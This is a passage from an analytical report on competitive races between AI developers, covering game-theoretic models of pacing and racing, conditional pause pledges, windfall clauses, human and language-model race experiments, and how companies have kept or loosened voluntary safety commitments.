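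Faster safety work favors pacing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 0.025 and 0.05, so pacing becomes possible at a danger of 0.04 and racing is no longer an equilibrium at 0.08. Greater danger also favors pacing. Patience does too if the danger grows as the frontier moves further ahead, because a patient company cares more about the later, more dangerous years of the race. Investors who want quick returns therefore make restraint harder. But safety research may not be enough by itself. When danger rises in proportion to the frontier's distance above the threshold, racing can be an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the companies can.

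The starting point matters too. Suppose λ is 0.08 and the companies are level but already above the threshold. They can stop and wait for safety to catch up, but while they wait they remain in danger and their profits do not grow. With the numbers above, waiting is worthwhile only if safety can catch up within about 2.3 years. Otherwise, they race even under the pacing strategy. This seems to me the most worrying result in the paper, since people usually call for pacing because they think safety work has already fallen behind.

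Cooperation between companies does not always make the public safer. In the part of the middle region where *r* + λ is less than α, both companies can do better by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

This analysis assumes that the two companies agree on where the threshold is and how dangerous it is to cross. Real developers have no reliable way to measure either. If one puts the danger at 0.04 and the other at 0.08, the first will want to race and the second will want a deal.

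### Hidden models and slow detection

Developers use their newest models internally before they release them, so a rival may see a company's progress only after a delay. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, and assumes that during the lag the model earns nothing, poses no risk and is invisible to the rival. The assumption of no risk leaves out internal use, which the break-in at Hugging Face showed can be dangerous.

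A company that secretly moves from speed *g* to full speed can build a lead of (1 − *g*) times the lag, which is the time its rival takes to notice. The rival can then race too, but it cannot undo the lead. Below the lower cutoff, joint pacing fails at any lag. Above the upper cutoff, it can survive any lag. Between the cutoffs, it survives only if the lag is short enough.

In the constant-danger example, pacing can survive a lag of about eight years when λ is 0.08, two years when it is 0.06, and two and a half months when it is 0.051. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when restraint is only slightly more profitable than racing. In a faster-moving industry, where every yearly rate was ten times as high, these lags would be one-tenth as long.

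Pacing is also never the only possible outcome in this version of the model, because racing forever is a Nash equilibrium for two companies that start level, at every lag and every level of danger. If one slows down alone, the other still pushes the frontier forward, so the first loses profit without making anyone safer.

Embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by reporting on internal models before release. In the static race model, where each company chooses only once, knowing rivals' capabilities can make companies less careful. But here companies can respond to each other, so the information helps them deter cheating. A sensible compromise might be for evaluators to report that a company has exceeded an agreed pace without revealing exactly how far ahead or behind it is.

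*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) found that faster information can still have awkward effects. In this earlier model, stopping is permanent, and danger comes only from advancing the frontier. If two companies each see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past a certain point, because each knows that if it stops, the other will too. The same argument applies to more than two companies. However, the companies always advance the frontier at least as far as a monopolist would.

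When news of a stop arrives late, the company that stopped falls behind a rival that is still racing, and the danger continues in the meantime. If the delay is long enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither company gains by stopping first. In one of the paper's examples, racing leads to disaster after one year on average, and racing until disaster is an equilibrium only if news of a stop takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. Quite poor monitoring would therefore be enough to rule out this equilibrium if each company were sure that the other was rational.

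This changes if each company doubts that its rival is rational. Suppose each thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that the other is rational, and that an irrational rival will never stop. In the same example, the possible outcomes then depend on the average delay as follows.

| Average delay in learning of a stop | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Three years | Rational companies may stop together immediately, or race until disaster |
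| One year | They race until disaster in every equilibrium |
| Six months | Stopping first becomes worthwhile |

Cutting the monitoring delay from three years to one makes things worse because each company then loses little by racing until it sees the other stop, so both wait. With a six-month delay, a company that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow soon enough to make the risk worthwhile. I would not take the exact delays seriously, since they depend on the race being extremely dangerous and the companies having very little trust in each other. But the example gives a reason to combine better monitoring with an agreement on who stops when.

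### Why another model predicts a race regardless

Tan (2026) reaches a far bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, using a model that first appeared in December 2025. In the model, two players each decide whether to deploy artificial general intelligence before the other does. The winner takes nearly everything if the system is safe, but both suffer the same catastrophe if it is not.

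Suppose deployment costs 10 and has an 80 percent chance of being safe. A safe system is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, while a catastrophe costs each player 600. The player that deploys first can expect

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 600 − 10 = −50.

The player that deploys first can expect −50, and the player that lets its rival deploy can expect −120. Both expect to lose, but going first is better by 70. If a catastrophe causes a loss of 6,000 instead of 600, the payoffs become −1,130 and −1,200. The advantage of going first is still 70 because the larger loss lowers both payoffs equally.

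Tan calls the range of prizes for which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In this example, a player prefers leading to following once the prize exceeds 12.5, but expects to gain from deploying only once it exceeds 162.5. A worse catastrophe raises the second threshold but not the first, so the region grows. A player that thinks it is more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it believes the rival's system would have only a 70 percent chance of being safe, its advantage from going first rises from 70 to 130, and a worse catastrophe would now increase that advantage further.

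The result depends on comparing only two outcomes, in which one player or the other deploys. Tan defends this by saying that the race is already under way, so a player should assume its opponent will accelerate. But if neither deploys, both get 0, which is better than −50. With these payoffs, waiting is the best reply to a rival that waits, and the game is another stag hunt.

A larger catastrophe then does give a player more reason to wait, unless the player is almost certain that its rival will deploy. If a player that waits thinks its rival will deploy with probability *q*, waiting is worth −120*q*, so deploying first is better only if *q* is above about 42 percent. If the catastrophe means a loss of 6,000, that threshold rises to 94 percent.

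*Cooperating against Catastrophe* reaches a more hopeful result than Tan's because each company can see the other's speed and respond to it, so slowing down can change what the rival does. Tan's players each make one irreversible decision, and waiting has no effect on the rival. Tan also assumes that coming second is worth almost nothing, while in Fudenberg and Koh's models a company that is slightly behind earns slightly less. I think Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions are closer to the present industry, in which developers release AI models repeatedly and watch each other closely. Tan's may fit a final stage in which one more release could decide the outcome.

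The period just before deployment could be a problem even for companies that had cooperated until then. Tan suggests that reliable monitoring would reduce the pressure to race while neither side was close to deployment, since each could see that it had time. Near the end, a company that was behind could learn from the same monitoring that its rival was about to win, and might rush out an unsafe system first.

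Tan also predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race, because it would change only the players' estimate of a loss that cancels out. The break-in at Hugging Face is a partial test. Afterwards, OpenAI briefly paused its training and the heads of rival companies endorsed pacing, which is more than the model predicts. But the companies kept releasing stronger models, so the test hardly refutes Tan.

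### Pledges to pause if others do

Some developers say they would stop if their rivals did. Fudenberg and Koh recount that an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would join, and he said "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

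Anthropic took the same position in June, when it offered to pause if its rivals verifiably did. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes the offer as a public statement that a market-leading company is prepared to halt its most important work on that condition. The sentence he quotes, from *When AI builds itself*, is more guarded. Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", and only if the systems needed to check on other developers existed. This is a forecast with no date or speed limit, and Anthropic would face no penalty if it proved wrong.

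The same document explains why the conditions are hard to meet. Several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms and be able to confirm that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and the chips they use have many other purposes. Anthropic pointed out that even detecting a breach, which is less demanding than verifying that everyone is complying, is harder for AI than for other technologies.

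Older versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic has since dropped that commitment. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The blogger thezvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy contained "no commitments, only statements of intent".

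Kaplan's reasoning fits the models above, in which a company that is level with its rival cannot lower the danger by slowing down alone. A conditional pledge avoids this problem, since the company gives up nothing unless others join. But if every company promises to stop only once the others have stopped, they can all keep racing without breaking their promises.

Agreeing on a common date to stop would help. In the *Racing to Ruin* example with a three-year delay, a company should stop first only if it thinks its rival is at least 24 percent likely to be rational. If both have agreed to stop on the same day, the threshold falls to 7.5 percent. But experience suggests that a proposed date is useless without assurance that others will observe it. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with existential risk, called on all developers to pause large training runs for six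 months. Tens of thousands of people signed its open letter, but no developer paused. Felstead argues that this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

Felstead also describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that would replace the date with a test result. Evaluators would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it, and other developers would learn of the failure and pause work on similar models. They would all resume once they met defined safety thresholds. This answers Anthropic's questions about what starts and ends a pause, and no company has to judge its rivals' intentions before it stops. But every developer must accept the same tests and trust whoever runs them. Competition law may also be an obstacle, because the commitments and checks that make a pause credible also make it look like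 an agreement between competitors to limit supply.

### Sharing the winner's profits

As an alternative to closer monitoring, developers could make winning less valuable by adopting a windfall clause, a pledge to give away part of any enormous profits. In the static race model, the clause makes the leader safer by reducing enmity, which is how much a company minds losing to a rival. With a lead of 0.2, halving enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8, so the chance of disaster falls from 60 to 20 percent.

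Under such a clause, the winner would have to give away two thirds of its windfall to halve enmity, according to the formulas of Bova and colleagues. This assumes, as before, that a company values a donated dollar half as much as one it keeps. The leader's expected payoff would still rise from 0.40 to 0.53, and the runner-up's from 0.20 to 0.40. If both pledged three quarters, the leader would become completely safe and the payoffs would rise to 0.63 and 0.50.

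This depends on the companies caring where the money goes. In this example, no clause benefits the leader if it values a donated dollar at less than about 29 cents. A company so far ahead that it can already be completely safe also gains nothing by joining. Bova and colleagues find that companies usually benefit more from a clause when the race is more dangerous, so the clause is most attractive in a close race, where it is also most useful.

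How much of the prize the winner must give up also depends on who receives it. Tan suggests giving it to the loser, which makes winning less valuable and losing less bad. In the example above, where a catastrophe means a loss of 600, the loser would have to receive 48 percent of the prize before the players waited as long as their joint interest requires. If the winner instead gave the money to causes that neither player valued, it would have to give away 96 percent to get the same result. However, a transfer to the loser would probably be less popular with the public than a donation.

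Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only if every competitor has signed, so that no company can benefit from a safer race without signing. No company then risks giving up profits alone. But any single competitor could block the clause by refusing to sign, and a company founded later would not have signed.

The hardest part is getting the winner to pay. Bova and colleagues find that companies rarely want to abandon a clause when they learn who is ahead, because they still prefer having it to having none. Once the race is over, however, the winner has already gained whatever safety the clause provided and would be richer if it kept the money. Its rivals can no longer threaten to race, so only the courts can enforce the promise. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a windfall this large might have the power to disrupt legal proceedings.

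## How do people and AI models behave in experimental races?

Game theory can show that two developers might settle on either mutual restraint or mutual racing, but it often can't predict which. Several research groups have studied this by putting people, and more recently language models, into small versions of the race. Older laboratory experiments are also relevant because they tested whether people can restrain each other by talking or by punishing those who don't cooperate.

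### A two-player race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the task. Each played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so players could not plan for a last round. The game builds on a formal race model in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which careful teams pay a cost and develop more slowly.

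The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, and players who tied got 50 each. Both players also earned points every round. If both chose Safe, each got 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each got 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player got 0.6.

At the end of the race, a player who had won or tied could lose everything earned in it. The probability of this loss was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40 percent chance of losing everything. A player who came second faced no risk.

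The table gives a player's expected points if both players stick to one choice throughout. The figures follow from formulas in the paper.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

When the maximum risk is 10 percent, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does, and the players even earn slightly more if both choose it. At 60 and 90 percent, the payoffs in the table form a stag hunt.

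Players can also mix Safe and Unsafe choices, which makes restraint harder to sustain. If the maximum risk is 60 percent, the race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once wins by half a step. That player has less than a 7 percent chance of losing everything and can expect about 103 points instead of 59. It is therefore not an equilibrium for both players to choose Safe unconditionally. Full safety is also not an equilibrium for equally capable teams in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues.

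### What the players did

People chose Unsafe often at every level of risk. From the second round on, they did so 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that the 90 percent group would be more careful than the 60 percent group, but the data did not support this. Nor did the data support their prediction that a player's attitude to risk, which they measured with a choice between gambles, would affect how often the player chose Unsafe.

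The higher rate in the 10 percent group is hard to interpret. Fernández Domingos and Han added this group after seeing how the first two had behaved, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group and 43 percent in the 90 percent group. The difference between the 10 percent group and the other two is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in an analysis that accounts for players' backgrounds and the influence of paired players on each other.

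The rival's behavior seems to have mattered more than the level of risk. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This resembles the conditional restraint in the models of repeated games. But Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan this analysis before they saw the data. Their planned analysis, which allows for some pairs taking more risks than others throughout, put the figure at 1.3, an effect small enough to be due to chance.

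The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result is only borderline statistically significant. If a player had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern seems to reverse. The effect of being behind is hard to isolate, partly because Unsafe moves put players ahead, so the leaders at any moment include many people who were inclined to take risks anyway.

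The experiment captures the temptation to match a rival's speed and the uncertainty about when the race will end. But the stakes were small, with a 100-point prize worth £2, and players could not negotiate. The experiment also leaves out secrecy, because players saw each other's moves, progress and accumulated risk after every round.

The experiment's most important omission may be harm to others. An unsafe winner could lose only its own earnings, while its rival kept whatever it had made. A real disaster could also hurt rivals and the public. Developers could be more careful than the players if they expected to suffer from a rival's mistake. But if outsiders would bear most of the damage, developers have less reason to be careful than the players, who chose Unsafe more than half the time even though they bore all the risk themselves.

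### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compared the human players with seven language models that played the same game against copies of themselves. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano did so only 17 percent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 33 percent, while Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54 percent.

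The models also responded differently to risk. The table gives the percentage of Unsafe choices at each risk level for people, from the second round on, and for the five models with published rates.

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64 | 56 | 56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58 | 50 | 57 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 54 |
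| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84 | 71 | 63 |

Claude Opus 5 had the sharpest response. It chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

A model with a human-like average may still play quite differently from people. Pham and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict each player's next choice. The rival's last move carried 48 percent of the weight in the prediction for people, but only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. The models also played in fewer ways. The researchers grouped similar games and found eleven common patterns of play. All eleven occurred among the human players, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two.

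Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84 to 87 percent of the time across these group sizes. The points available in each round also changed with the number of players, and each combination of model, group size and risk level had only ten races, so these figures do not establish whether more competitors make a race more or less dangerous.

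The effect of being behind was also inconsistent. Without special instructions, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often in last place (33 percent) than in the lead (20 percent). When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, it chose Unsafe less often in last place (50 percent) than in the lead (63 percent). As with the human players, this may be because players get into the lead by taking risks.

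Changing the described executive from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised the rate of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured appetite for risk had almost no connection with how they played. Giving a model a personality to make it more realistic may therefore determine the result of the experiment.

It's also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time, and the expected payoff only 17 percent. Presenting the same game with a different story shifted its rate of choosing Unsafe by up to 34 percentage points. Stronger models would probably do better on such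 a test, but a sensible-looking move doesn't prove that a model understands the position.

These results count against using language models as stand-ins for companies when testing a policy, because the choice of model could easily matter more than the policy. Suppose a government used the increase in maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent as a rough test of whether harsher consequences would make developers more careful. It would find that unsafe choices fell by 18 points in simulations with Gemini 3 Flash but rose by 7 points with GPT-5.4-nano, while they hardly changed among human players. Some of these differences may be noise, since only 20 players of each model faced each level of risk.

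Simulations with models are still an inexpensive way to test a game before people play it. They can reveal strategies that the designers overlooked or mistakes in the rules. Researchers should use several different models and check that each can follow the game. But they need human players to estimate how much a policy would change human behavior.

### Talking and punishing without a regulator

The players in these races could influence each other only by their choice of speed. Developers can also talk to each other, and they can try to punish a rival for breaking an agreement. Researchers have studied communication and punishment in experiments on common-pool resources, such as fisheries, which many people share and each person's use depletes. Participants typically divide tokens between a private investment with a fixed return and a shared one whose average return falls as people put more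 into it. Each person is tempted to overuse the shared investment, and everyone earns less as a result, much as in a race between developers.

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested the view that people cannot make credible promises unless an outside authority enforces them. Some groups could talk, either once or repeatedly, but could not enforce what they agreed. Others could penalize each other repeatedly but could not talk. A third set talked once and could then penalize each other in later rounds. Standard game theory predicts that none of this would help, because talk does not bind anyone and a selfish person would not pay to punish someone else.

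In her 2009 Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom reports that isolated and anonymous people overuse a shared resource, but that just letting them talk reduces the overuse and raises their joint earnings. Her experiments also found that many people will pay their own money to punish free riders, according to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on her work.

The magazine Reason adjusted the results of a later experiment to compare games of equal length. It estimated that groups would harvest 530 tokens with neither talk nor punishment, 882 with talk alone and 902 with both. The first estimate is based on the assumption that groups without either would do as badly throughout as they did in their worst games, so the implied 66 percent gain from talking is probably too high. On these estimates, punishment added very little once people could talk.

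People may still need persuading to accept a system with penalties. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) had 84 participants play 30 rounds of a game in which they could contribute to a common fund. Before each round, everyone chose between a group whose members could pay to punish or reward one another and one whose members could not. About a third began in the group with punishment, but by the last round more than 90 percent had joined it. Its members were then contributing almost all they had, while contributions in the other group had collapsed.

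This suggests that developers who at first refuse to join a voluntary agreement with penalties might join after seeing it work. But each group in the experiment had its own fund, so people outside the group with punishment got nothing from its members' contributions and could not damage its fund. A developer outside a safety agreement, by contrast, can benefit from the members' caution and still endanger them.

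The experiments on shared resources are more like the AI race in this respect, because one participant's overuse affects all the others. But everyone affected is a player who can respond, whereas most people at risk from an AI disaster have no part in developers' negotiations. The stakes in the experiments are also small. Agreements are easier to keep when people can see what is happening. In one later experiment on a shared resource, limiting what people knew about each other's actions made it harder for them to develop effective rules, even when they could talk. Developers who keep their newest models secret would face the same difficulty.

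### Agreements in a simulated crisis

Secrecy and national rivalry play a much larger part in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions held between September 2020 and July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players. Players included university students, staff of think tanks and AI companies, and people attending effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common. At least 39 sessions included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

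The players form four teams, two representing the US and Chinese governments and two representing large technology companies. In each turn, which covers about two years, a team divides its research effort between projects and takes up to two policy actions of its own invention, which it can keep secret from the other teams. A facilitator then decides what happens, often with the help of dice. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it must roll dice to find out whether it is safe.

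Companies repeatedly raced each other while telling governments how important safety was, and they often neglected safety until the last moment. Teams also repeatedly spied on each other and stole research. They usually divided into an American and a Chinese bloc, and in quite a few games the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI. Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and they often broke those agreements. In almost every game, the facilitators explicitly offered teams a chance to delay deployment because of immediate safety concerns, but no team ever took it.

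Some of the games with better outcomes included an earlier pause, which gave teams time to check that their systems were safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that good outcomes nearly always required the teams to coordinate. This suggests that an agreement is more likely to work if the parties make it while the prize is still far off. That fits Tan's argument that monitoring calms a race at first but may cause panic near the end.

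The failed agreements in Intelligence Rising are consistent with the successes in the laboratory because the conditions differed. The laboratory groups could usually see what their agreement had achieved and respond in the next round. Teams in Intelligence Rising could cheat in secret, and a team that cheated in the final turn could not be punished later. Companies might also cheat if they thought a real race was about to end.

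We cannot tell from Gruetzemacher and colleagues' games how often any of this would happen in reality. The evidence comes from the memories of three facilitators, who also designed the game and helped write the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 sessions, and they describe most patterns with phrases such as "quite a few games" instead of counts. They also discussed their experiences with each other between sessions, so their observations of the 43 games are not independent.

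The rules also made some of the results more likely. The designers deliberately had companies race ahead unless governments acted early. When teams agreed to slow down, the facilitator could privately ask each one whether it wanted to cheat, which may have given some players the idea. Players also knew the game was about AI catastrophe, so they may have acted out the story they expected.

The sessions are better evidence of what can go wrong. A negotiator could use them to check whether a proposed agreement would survive a theft of research, a change of US president or an attack by the losing side. The game includes hidden moves and disasters that affect everyone, which the two-player race leaves out. But its players lose nothing real when the game ends badly. Neither the public nor smaller companies have a team, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that start-ups turned out to be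 far more important to AI development than the game's designers assumed.

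## Do shared norms and voluntary pledges hold when they become costly?

In the Intelligence Rising games, teams often broke their agreements to slow down. Real developers have been making voluntary safety promises to governments since 2023, and the promises they have most clearly kept also served their business. A few developers have given up something valuable for safety, but it is hard to tell whether a promise was the reason.

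### How a norm can hold among parties who disagree

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis explained how people can settle on a rule that nobody imposes. In one of his examples, the telephone exchange in Oberlin, Ohio, used to cut off local calls after three minutes. Two people who wanted to keep talking got a busy signal if both rang back and stayed disconnected if both waited. Residents came to expect the original caller to ring back. Lewis defined a convention as a regularity that people conform to, expect others to conform to, and prefer to conform to as long as others do, although another rule would have worked too.

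Lewis's account assumes that the parties' interests mostly coincide, so it fits the common-rule game, in which two developers both want to share a safety test, but not the prisoner's dilemma. A developer that would gain by breaking a rule its rivals follow needs some other reason to comply.

Cristina Bicchieri, also a philosopher, describes such a reason in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). In her account, a social norm exists when enough people know a rule and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must expect enough others to follow it, and they must believe that enough others think they ought to follow it and might punish them if they do not. If these conditions fail, people can know a norm and still ignore it.

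Norms of this kind can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In the earlier example, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each developer, mutual racing 2, racing alone 4 and restraint alone 1. Suppose that racing against a rival that holds back brings disapproval worth *d*, while nobody blames a developer for racing against another racer. Racing alone is then worth 4 − *d*, so if *d* is greater than 1, restraint is the best reply to restraint. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when

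3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) > (4 − *d*)*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which gives *p* > 1/*d*.

A developer needs to be more than 67 percent sure that its rival will show restraint when *d* is 1.5, but only 33 percent sure when *d* is 3. If *d* stays at 1.5 and the value of racing alone rises from 4 to 6, the norm fails, because a lone racer gets 4.5, more than the 3 it would get from restraint.

People also seem to be influenced more by what others do than by what others approve of. In an experiment by Bicchieri and Erte Xiao (2009), people divided money between themselves and a stranger after learning how earlier participants had behaved and what those participants thought was right. When the two conflicted, people mostly followed what earlier participants had done. This is discouraging for AI developers, who agree in public that everyone should be careful but can see each other releasing stronger models.

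Parties can agree on a norm without agreeing on the reasons for it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement". Some people may support a law protecting endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, and others because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. Similarly, one developer might hire a safety auditor because it fears a catastrophe, and another because it hopes to avoid regulation.

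Developers can agree on a practice, such as auditing, more easily than on principles, but their different reasons for agreeing start to matter when the practice starts to hurt their business. If an auditor finds a problem that would delay an important model, a developer that agreed to audits because it fears a catastrophe has a reason to wait, while one that agreed in order to avoid regulation has a reason to look for a more lenient auditor.

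Most of what developers have promised since 2023 is either good for their business anyway or requires them to give up very little. A good record on those promises is therefore only weak evidence of how they would behave if keeping a promise meant giving up an advantage, for example by delaying a finished model.

### What companies did after the 2023 pledges

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models by attacking them, to share information about risks, and to protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them can run it.

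*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments. A company got a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored 83 percent, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon and Meta 67, Nvidia 50 and Apple 13.

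The average hides large differences between promises.

| Promise | Companies that showed they had kept it |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 of 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Test models for every kind of risk listed | 2 of 16 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 of 16 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 of 16 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 of 16 |
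| Help citizens understand AI | 0 of 16 |

Every company reports its models' capabilities, which also helps sell them. Sharing non-public information with the government has no such benefit, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they did it. But the burden of keeping a promise does not explain every result, because no company scored the point for helping citizens understand AI, which is presumably inexpensive. Companies may also neglect a promise because it is vague or nobody is waiting for the result.

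The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 of them scored zero. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9 percent, but the company scores it describes imply 17.) These low scores do not prove that security was poor, because a company may have good reasons to keep its defences private and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. In other respects the scoring was generous. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

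The White House had not set up any way to monitor the commitments or to tell the public how companies were carrying them out. Under Bicchieri's account, this weakens a norm because companies cannot tell whether their rivals are complying, and nobody can disapprove of a breach they do not know about.

### From Seoul to company safety frameworks

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies made a commitment that could cost them much more. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that twenty companies promised to define the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to "develop or deploy" a model at all if they could not keep it below those levels. They also promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would do this. By November 2025, eight of the twenty had not published one, including all three Chinese signatories (MiniMax, Zhipu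 and 01.ai).

Existing frameworks mainly concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that acts autonomously, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. A typical framework defines a dangerous capability, commits the company to test for it, and describes what the company will do if a model has it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would score only 54 percent, three times the median. The study also found much of the wording too vague to tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

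At least one company has said openly that it may relax its rules if a rival does. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

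This clause turns the conditional preference that Bicchieri describes into company policy. It is more honest than an absolute promise that the company would abandon under pressure, and the requirement to announce any change gives rivals some warning. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions apply. If several developers adopted similar clauses, one careless release could allow all of them to lower their standards.

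Companies can also loosen their frameworks without waiting for a rival. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced each commitment through successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. If every new commitment counts as a strengthening, just under half of all changes loosened something, so we can't conclude that the frameworks have simply become weaker.

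The companies' descriptions of these changes are harder to defend. Where a company published an account of its revision, Zhu checked whether the account showed which commitments had changed and in which direction. For 64 percent of material changes, it did not. In about half of these cases the account mentioned the general type of commitment, but in the rest it gave no hint. Companies failed to identify 70 percent of weakenings, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings.

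Google DeepMind's framework once defined one danger level partly as AI that accelerated research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. A later version dropped the number and the dates and referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement said that DeepMind had "sharpened" its capability levels. Without the number, outsiders have a much harder time telling whether a model has reached that level.

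Zhu used AI models to help classify the changes and check the results, and no other person independently did either. When other models repeated part of the work, they often disagreed about whether a change was fully or partly announced, but agreed much more about which changes were not announced at all. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but companies could easily fix this by publishing a marked-up copy of each revision. Anthropic has done this for five of the seven revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. One of the two exceptions is the largest revision, in which it dropped its commitment to pause if safeguards were not ready.

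### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. The six were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk of xAI, now part of SpaceX.

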